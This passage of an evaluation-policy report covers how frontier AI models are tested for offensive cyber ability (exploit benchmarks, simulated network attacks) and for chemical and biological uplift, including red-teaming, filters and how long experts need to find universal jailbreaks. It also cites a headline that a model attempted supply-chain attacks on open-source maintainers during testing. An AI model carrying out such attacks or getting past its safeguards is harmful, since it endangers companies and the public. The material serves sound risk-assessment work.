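It could not tell partly because it had too few long puzzles. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the cap of 2.5 million tokens that AISI imposes to keep results comparable across years. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the cap. If those six are a random sample of long tasks, a perfect score is still compatible (at the usual 95% level) with a true success rate as low as 61%, since 0.61⁶ is about 5%. The results therefore can't establish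 that Mythos Preview is 80% reliable on day-long tasks, or rule out that its horizon is many times longer.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

In an exploit-writing test, the model receives a real vulnerability and must write a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 of these tasks, built from previously reported flaws. Of the tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 involve the Linux kernel.

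For each task, the model receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. By default, it doesn't see the official fix, which would reveal the flaw's cause. It has two hours to obtain a flag that it can reach only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have.

To pass, a model must capture the flag by using the flaw it was assigned. Software often has several flaws, so an AI judge reviews the record of each attempt that captures the flag to check that the model used the right one. The researchers compared two judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts every time, and the other wrongly credited two attempts in which the model had used an unrelated flaw.

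With safeguards disabled and the target software's standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 of the 898 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). The next best model, GPT-5.4, solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15. Only the less accurate judge marked Mythos Preview's attempts. If its error rate was the same as in the check, it marked about five of the 157 wrongly, too few to change the ranking.

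The counts of 157 and 120 are arguably the wrong numbers for judging danger, because they exclude cases in which the model got in through some other flaw, and a criminal could use any flaw that works. With those cases included, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210. Excluding them makes for a fairer comparison between models, though.

Standard defences stopped most of the exploits, but a company that relied on them alone would still have been open to dozens. When Wang and colleagues switched these defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of its 157 and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120.

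Other features of the test lower the scores. Each model had one attempt per task. Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks without levelling off when given six hours instead of two, and all the runs together solved 239. Not every task has a known exploit, so some may be impossible and the highest achievable score is unknown. The tasks also leave out Windows, iPhones and Android. The most important limitation is that the model is given the flaw, while a real attacker often has to find one.

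Irregular, a company that evaluates models for developers, tests this kind of search on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any at the top level, "Elite". Both did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the designers' difficulty ratings evidently didn't quite match how difficult the challenges were for the models.

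### Attacks on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts a multi-step attack. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens.

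AISI records both complete solves and the number of steps each run finished. The step count matters because a model that always gets stuck at step 30 is far more dangerous than one that never passes step 5, though neither completes the attack.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 runs. This result alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much in either direction by chance more than a third of the time.

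The better evidence comes from Cooling Tower, a cyber range with industrial control systems. No model had finished it until the later version did so in 3 of 10 runs. The earlier version had got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so its failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network because AISI built in a route for the model to find, no staff respond to intruders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

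### Zero Energy

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research and follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted attack route. The models' goal was to gain administrative control of the firm's research systems, and they received no login details.

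AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and a technical fault unrelated to the model ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

Headlines featured the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that setting the five hours against the five months spent building the range, as some coverage did, compares passing a test with building one. AISI had no times for human attackers to compare with. It was more struck by how the models formed hypotheses,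 ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen any model do in its ranges before.

Three conditions limit what follows from the result:

- **Safeguards off.** AISI disabled the protections that OpenAI applies in public use. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to talk the model past its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, according to OpenAI's *path to astra*. A member of the public would therefore have much more trouble getting this kind of help.
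- **No active defenders.** Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. The runs don't show whether the models could have avoided detection.
- **A head start.** A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the internet. AISI says that they in effect began as if an attacker already had a foothold.

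The head start matters most for interpreting the results, because the test covers only what an intruder can do once inside and doesn't show whether the models could have got in. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. Zorz lists further differences from a real company: one Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The small size could help or hinder an attacker, since a small network is simpler to navigate but has fewer ways in.

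Some of the test conditions made the task harder, since the models had no internet access and no human to steer them. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The main uncertainty is how much the test conditions affected the results, rather than chance. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions, at the 95% confidence level.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) gives the official British interpretation, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports its main points. The agency warned against treating the result as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation". But it said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into a proportion of British company networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's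 baseline security standards. It expected that defenders could detect such attacks. It also advised companies to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to install security updates on internet-facing systems within hours.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

The same tests can show how dangerous a model is even if its developer has not invited anyone to test it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and was about to publish its weights, which would let anyone download and run it. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's cyber skills.

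*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, models earn partial credit for each stage on the way to a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one run out of ten.

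The institutes called these results preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability relies on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that AISI has also acknowledged that its tests may slightly underestimate open models because it doesn't tune its set-up for them.

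Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the test tasks. The testers could measure the American models only with safeguards switched off. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts on ExploitGym. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal with no special access than the stronger American models.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was much stronger. In December AISI compared it with Claude Mythos 5, the leading closed model of June, on new ranges with better security than The Last Ones. On one of them, Doing Life, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. Neither model could solve Zero Energy.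 These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they show that a downloadable model had roughly reached Mythos 5's level.

### How quickly models exhaust the tests

A good test has to be hard enough that the best models sometimes fail. Few cyber tests have stayed that way for long.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert puzzles | None solved before April 2025 | 73% in April 2026 |
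| The Last Ones | Never completed before April 2026 | 6 or 7 runs in 10 for the best models by August |
| ExploitBench | Best models wrote full exploits for about half the flaws in July 2026 | Perfect score in September |
| Zero Energy | Five months to build | Solved in every completed run on first use |

Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench. ExploitGym is also quickly running out of unsolved tasks. In May the best single run solved 157 of its 898 tasks, and OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had failed to solve only 198. The two figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted every task that any of its models had ever solved.

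*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that he had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". Testers are at an economic disadvantage. AISI needed five months of expert work to build the range, then tested GPT-6.2 Astra on it in four days. At the median cost, model usage for all twelve runs would have come to about $2,000.

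A test that every strong model passes still shows that those models are dangerous in that respect, but it can't show how much further their abilities go or whether the next model is more dangerous. This weakens the EU Code's exemption for models that score no higher than a "safe reference model". If both models get full marks on easy puzzles, the new one scores no higher, however much more it can do. For cyber attack, the exemption should depend mainly on the Code's other condition, that the company has no other reason to expect greater risk.

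Testers can keep a range useful for longer by measuring how a model succeeds as well as whether it does. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost 61% less and took 64% less time than the other's. AISI could also measure noise by counting the alarms each run sets off, or end a run after a certain number of alarms. It has said it will build ranges with monitoring and real-time response, which would make them harder and more realistic.

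### Laboratory results and real attacks

By late 2026, officials had not seen a rise in attacks on real companies to match these capabilities. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security updates at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable increase in attacks. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, warned in November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but that experts still had not seen exploitation grow in line with the number of flaws being found.

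Cyber ranges may exaggerate the danger, since a range has no security team and a real company often does. But the lack of an observed rise in attacks is weaker evidence of this than it looks. Very few attackers have had the strongest models without safeguards, because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and OpenAI filters GPT-6 Astra. Astra only came out in September, so the observations mostly concern earlier models. Victims may also take months to discover an intrusion, and may never learn whether the intruder used AI.

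Real systems can also be easier to enter than a cyber range. In the 2026 evaluation incidents, models mostly got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. AISI hardened Zero Energy with expert advice, but nobody had done that for the systems in these incidents. An attacker who doesn't need to reach a particular company can also try hundreds and break into the least protected one.

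The lack of defenders is harder to dismiss, because a faster attack gives defenders less time to notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour, independent of other hours, and always expels intruders it notices. An attack that takes *t* hours then escapes notice with probability 0.9ᵗ. That is about 1% at GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours, about 20% at GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, and about 57% at 5.3 hours, the fastest run. If GPT-6.2 Astra would otherwise succeed every time, an attacker who tried 100 such companies would get through about 20 times and spend roughly $17,000 on model usage.

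Nobody knows the real hourly figure. It might be much higher for these models, because they had no reason to avoid detection and may have triggered alarms constantly. They might trigger fewer if instructed to avoid detection. Evaluators could measure this on a cyber range with a working security team, or through authorised attacks on companies that agree to them. In April, AISI planned to track how AI-assisted authorised attacks perform on real systems.

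Until those results arrive, range results probably best predict attacks on companies that resemble the range, with small networks, poor monitoring and an intruder already inside. They give companies with a good security team more reason to worry than before, but don't show how often an attack would succeed. AISI also did not measure how much the Astra models would help a skilled human attacker, although a skilled human working with a model is the most likely arrangement.

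### Weighing the defensive value

Finding and exploiting flaws are skills that help defenders as well as attackers. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and exploits show which flaws are serious enough to repair first.

Horne credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever and noted that the Linux project alone had repaired more than a thousand in a month. A software maker can protect every customer who installs a single repair, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

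A software patch protects customers only once they install it, and it tends to reveal where the flaw was. ExploitGym measures the ability to turn a known flaw into an exploit. GPT-5.5's successful attempts took about 50 minutes on average, and model usage cost about $260 per working exploit, including failed attempts. Standard defences were switched off in those runs, but the results suggest that a company that takes a month to install updates gives attackers far more time than they need.

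Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that AI currently favours attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker can run an agent on a stranger's network without caring if something breaks, but a hospital can't let one rewrite its patient-record system overnight. The NCSC's annual review takes a similar view of how AI helps attackers. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, though unlikely to change their goals.

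A company can quantify the model's defensive benefit in its risk estimate. In the earlier hospital example, the model raised criminal groups' success rate from 2% to 5%. If hospitals also used the model to repair their software, the repairs would have to prevent 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to bring the rate back to 2%. If the model also raised the number of groups from 40 to 100, the repairs would have to prevent 84% of those attacks to bring the total loss back to its original level.

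Those percentages are averages, and the benefit would be uneven. Hospitals with good technical staff might end up safer than before the model existed, while those without would face better-equipped attackers with the same old software. Timing also matters, because a defender who gets the model three months before attackers do can use that time to make repairs. A capability score doesn't measure any of this, so two models with identical results on Zero Energy could have opposite effects on hospitals, depending on who can use them first and how quickly hospitals install the repairs.

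## Misuse assessment: uplift and the strength of safeguards

Misuse assessment estimates how much a model would help a malicious person and how hard it would be to get that help from the released product. It mainly concerns biological and chemical weapons, though the same reasoning applies to cyber attack. Weapons are harder to test for than cyber attack because developers cannot ask volunteers to build one and count who succeeds. Testers have to infer the danger from exam questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work.

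### Calculating uplift

Uplift is the difference between two success rates:

uplift = success with the model − success with the best other tools

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people a year seriously try to make a chemical or biological weapon, and that each success harms 200 people. With textbooks and a search engine, 1% succeed. If they also had a new model, 3% would. The uplift is 2 percentage points, and the extra harm is

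50 × 0.02 × 200 = 200 people a year.

This figure depends heavily on what the attackers would otherwise have used:

| Best other tool | Success without the new model | Uplift | Extra people harmed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and a search engine | 1% | 2 points | 200 |
| An older, weaker chatbot | 1.5% | 1.5 points | 150 |
| A strong model that anyone can download | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 50 |

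A developer that tolerates at most 100 extra victims a year would withhold the model under the first two baselines but release it under the last, even though the model and the attackers are the same.

Developers have used different baselines. Anthropic has argued for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. A strict reading of "the best other tools" would include rivals' current models. With that baseline, a company can measure what its own release would change, but not the gradual growth in the success rate. If four companies in turn each release a model that adds half a point to the success rate, each can truthfully report an uplift of half a point while the rate rises from 1% to 3%. A fixed baseline shows this increase, but overstates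 how much harm any one company could prevent by withholding its model. Developers should probably report uplift against both baselines.

A model might also attract more attackers, as in the hospital example, and no trial can measure that effect. If it attracted 30 more, for a total of 80, the expected number of people harmed would be 80 × 0.03 × 200 = 480 a year, compared with 100 when attackers had only textbooks and a search engine.

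Severity matters most when the user is already skilled. Suppose that two expert teams a year each have a 0.1% chance of making something that harms a million people, and a model raises that chance to 0.2%. No realistic trial could detect an uplift of 0.1 percentage points, yet the expected extra harm is 2 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 2,000 people a year, ten times the first figure. Anthropic has separate thresholds for the two cases. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. Since June 2026, Anthropic has defined CB-2 as the ability to replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new kind.

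### Expert question sets

Exam questions are the easiest evidence to gather. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, which virologists wrote and reviewed. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. For each question, the model has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, and misjudging one statement makes the whole answer wrong. With six statements, a random guess has a 1 in 64 chance of being right.

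Human experts average about 22%. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties in early 2025, according to METR (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Scores from different developers aren't always comparable, because some developers use only part of the question set. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, excludes the 172 questions that require images.

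A high VCT score means that a model can give good advice when an expert asks a well-framed question. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when the answer is wrong. VCT is also no longer much use as a warning sign, because Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' average as notable, and the models it reported on in June and September all scored at least twice that average.

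### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists work with a version of the model that has few safeguards and judge how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic asks them to rate this uplift from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Under its decision rules for Mythos Preview, a median rating of 2 or more would be a meaningful sign of CB-1 capability. Ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would be a sign of CB-2.

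More than a dozen experts took part. The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave a 4. The experts praised the model for condensing weeks of reading into one session. They also found that it tended to propose elaborate designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and that it presented guesses as confidently as established facts.

These ratings are informed opinions without a control group. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Experts may also misjudge what a novice would get from the model. Several of the Mythos Preview reviewers thought the model helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that people are worst at spotting errors outside their own field.

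### Trials on paper

Controlled trials measure uplift directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Early trials found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI trial with 100 participants in which GPT-4 produced at most a mild improvement, too small to rule out chance. RAND compared attack plans from teams with and without a language model and found no significant difference, but the study had only 15 teams and used models from summer 2023.

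Human uplift trials were still rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The model-assisted group did notably better, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

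The clearest positive result since then comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 biology novices tasks from eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using several leading models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, typically did one task under one condition. Accuracy was about 5% without the models and over 17% with them. On VCT, novices scored 5% without the models and 28% with them, above the experts' 22%. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" seems to be an odds ratio, since 17% is only about 3.4 times 5%.

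Models gave no benefit on one task, in which participants received the published paper describing the method they needed. Participants with models scored 53%, and those without scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models would have helped with finding the paper, which was no longer necessary. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding and sorting information, and it would be smaller for an attacker who already had the right documents.

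Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights ran a much larger trial with more cautious findings. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for an assigned scenario. One group worked with a pre-release model and another with only a search engine. A third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. This design separates the model's value in creating a plan from its value in improving one. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model graded each plan at least four times.

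Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the uplift for radiological weapons met that standard, and biological weapons showed the least uplift of the four domains. Yet graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without improving people's plans much more than a search engine would.

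Amazon's standard could miss uplift that matters. It counts only improvements of at least 10 percentage points in the estimated chance of success. A model that raised that chance from 2% to 8% would not qualify, although it would quadruple the expected harm.

Anthropic's 2026 trials mostly involved people with doctorates. In the Mythos Preview trial, biologists had 16 hours to write a full laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. No participant produced a complete protocol, but the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors and did significantly better than the six with only the internet. Ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6.

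In June, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet, and reported "significant uplift". With three people in the control group, one unusually weak chemist could account for much of the difference. In a separate biology trial, five three-person teams wrote plans with the model's help, and reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

An exercise on defending crops from disease shows how much results from such small groups can vary. With Mythos 5, two of three teams of general biologists beat all three teams that included specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better.

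### Trials in the laboratory

The main laboratory trial produced a very different result from the exam questions. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading models as well as the internet. Participants worked alone over eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no safety filters, and the staff who assessed the work didn't know which participants had used the models.

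Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but with so few successes the true effect could be large in either direction. The trial was designed for success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. At the success rate observed without models, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

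Other measures somewhat favoured the models. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of model users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. Model users also tended to get further through each procedure. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned comparison. The result makes a very large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, but a smaller uplift that would still matter remains possible.

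The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported stronger effects in December 2025. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with access to models were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and AISI tested this in a real laboratory. AISI also found that novices with access to models could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Measuring uplift on those tasks would also require the success rate of similar people without a model.

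### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Participants | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 12 biologists with the model, 6 without | Written virus protocol | Significantly better protocols, none complete |
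| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | 7 chemists with the model, 3 without | Written chemical plans | Uplift reported, with a very small control group |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished with models, 6.6% without |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A model can supply the answer to a multiple-choice question, but in a laboratory the participant still has to carry out every step. If a procedure has ten steps and a novice completes each with 75% probability, the chance of finishing is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Raising the probability on two of those steps to 95% increases the chance of finishing to only 9%. A trial needs a large number of participants to detect that difference, even though the model helped substantially with those two steps.

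People also get less out of a model than it can offer. In many of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, models working alone scored higher than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of model users never uploaded an image to ask what they were looking at, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The results therefore describe typical users with a few hours' training, and a determined attacker might learn to use the models better.

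The models' own mistakes explain part of the laboratory result. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one task. The original analysis suggested that 56 model users had chosen the right materials but only 12 of them had then succeeded at the bench (21%). But many of the 56 had ordered both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect new trials to show more uplift. Nobody has yet repeated the full trial with the newer models.

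### Testing the safeguards

All this evidence concerns models whose safeguards were off or posed little obstacle. To estimate the risk from a released product, testers also have to measure how often its safeguards fail.

The simplest method is a refusal test, in which testers send the model a fixed list of requests and count how many harmful ones it declines. *BioTIER* (2026) is a benchmark of this kind for biology. A good test also includes legitimate questions, because a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score on the harmful ones but be useless to legitimate users such as medical students.

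Filters sit outside the model, read the conversation and block it if it looks dangerous. Testers measure the same two kinds of error. Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones. If users ask a million biology questions in a day and 100 of them are harmful, the filter blocks 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones.

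Some companies limit misuse by checking who the user is. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that restrict advanced biology research. Requests that trigger the filters go to an older model. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the restricted abilities through Mythos 5.

Refusal rates are hard to interpret when the user is trying to get round the safeguards. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's cyber tests was 91.5%. If a biological filter stopped the same share of attempts, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). One answer is of little use to a person who needs dozens. But attempts are not independent if the attacker finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, because the same technique can then be used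 to get all the answers.

For that reason, UK AISI measures how long its experts need to find such a technique. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that they found one in every system they had tested. For biological misuse, however, the time they needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government described this as an increase from minutes to several hours, and noted that protection still varies between companies.

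Seven hours of expert work would deter someone acting on impulse, but not an organised group. The figure also measures only the effort of finding a technique. If the finder shares it, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer repairs the weakness, so the speed of repair matters as much as the hours. Rival models have changed a great deal since AISI published its figure, so several hours may no longer be typical, and the time needed could now be longer or shorter.

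Zhang and colleagues offer a less direct measure. Of their participants with access to models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This is worrying, but it isn't a test of how strong the safeguards were, because the participants were answering benchmark questions. A student might legitimately ask many of these questions, and a filter built to stop weapons work might reasonably let them through.

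Developers can also repeat an uplift trial with the safeguards on, to assess both uplift and the strength of the safeguards at once. Amazon did something similar after the radiological result. It trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had produced the uplift, and it updated its content filters. In follow-up tests under the same rules, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

In the invented example, suppose that the new model's safeguards stop 90% of attackers, who go back to textbooks and a search engine. The overall success rate is then

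0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 3% = 1.2%,

and the extra harm falls from 200 people a year to 20. If the blocked attackers can download the strong rival model instead, the success rate is 2.55%. The developer has done its part, since its release adds only five victims a year, but the total is still 255.

These safeguards offer no protection if someone steals the model's weights. In June, Anthropic judged that a sophisticated state making a determined effort could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards. It knew of no sign that such states were prioritizing this, and still rated the overall risk as low, though higher than for any earlier model.

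### Whether practical skill is the bottleneck

Sceptics object that most of these tests exaggerate the danger, because making a weapon depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill and experience that a chatbot can't pass on. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, likewise describes skill rather than knowledge as often the main barrier for an untrained person. The sceptics' best evidence is the laboratory trial, in which 5% of model users finished the core tasks, compared with the 27% that experts and experienced forecasters had predicted.

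Scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also builds some of the tests, reply that the objection groups together skills of very different difficulty. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without a teacher, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest routes to harm don't require it. The laboratory trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices managed to grow cells without a model, a task that was thought to depend on tacit knowledge. Far fewer completed the later tasks, which supports the sceptics.

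The objection also applies mainly to novices. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and may lack only knowledge from a neighbouring field, which is where reviewers found the models most useful. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents can now do some biological design work by themselves, which lets experts test many more designs. As the earlier calculation showed, a tiny uplift for experts could matter more than a large one for beginners. But there are far fewer experts, and trials with a dozen biologists can't measure effects that small.

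Those who favour acting early argue that waiting for proof of harm means waiting too long, because the proof might be an attack and trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their last session, and by then the companies had released newer models. Anthropic has acted on this reasoning. It says it can't be fully confident whether its recent models have CB-1 capability, so it protects them as though they do.

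This seems right for protections that impose a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. A filter that inconveniences some biologists is easy to remove if the danger turns out to be small, whereas nobody can recall published weights. But without a limit, the argument would justify any restriction, because no trial can prove that a model is harmless. The sceptics are entitled to ask what result would persuade a developer to relax its protections. Repeating the laboratory trial would answer them if it used current models, had enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate, and followed a rule set beforehand for what to do after each outcome. If the trial again found little difference, the case for restricting ordinary users would be weaker, but there would still be reason to check experts who ask for the most advanced help.

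## Misinformation, manipulation and online abuse

A weapons assessment looks for rare events that could harm many people at once. Misinformation, manipulation and online abuse mostly do their damage through a large number of smaller harms, and the total often depends on how widely a model's output spreads. Rules tend to group four harms that need different tests:

- **False statements made by mistake.** Testers can ask a model questions with known answers and count its errors. The harm depends on use. A chatbot that gets 1% of medical questions wrong will give 100,000 wrong answers if people ask it ten million.
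- **Deliberate persuasion at scale.** Testers can check on the model alone whether it agrees to write propaganda. They need human participants to find out whether the propaganda works, and neither test shows how many people would ever read it.
- **Fraud and harassment of individuals.** A test of the model alone shows whether it will write a scam message, but not whether anyone would fall for it.
- **Sexual imagery made without consent.** Making the image already wrongs the person it depicts, so a test of the model alone captures more of the danger here than it does for the other three. Sharing the image makes the harm worse.

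### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers ask each participant to rate a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100. They then randomly assign participants to a conversation in which a model tries to persuade them or, for the control group, a conversation about a neutral topic. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the persuasion group ends at 61 and the control group at 52. The effect is 9 points rather than 11, because the control group's ratings rose by 2 points without any persuasion. If the averages are 56 and 52 a month later, 4 of the 9 points remain.

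Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and shows who disagreed at the start.

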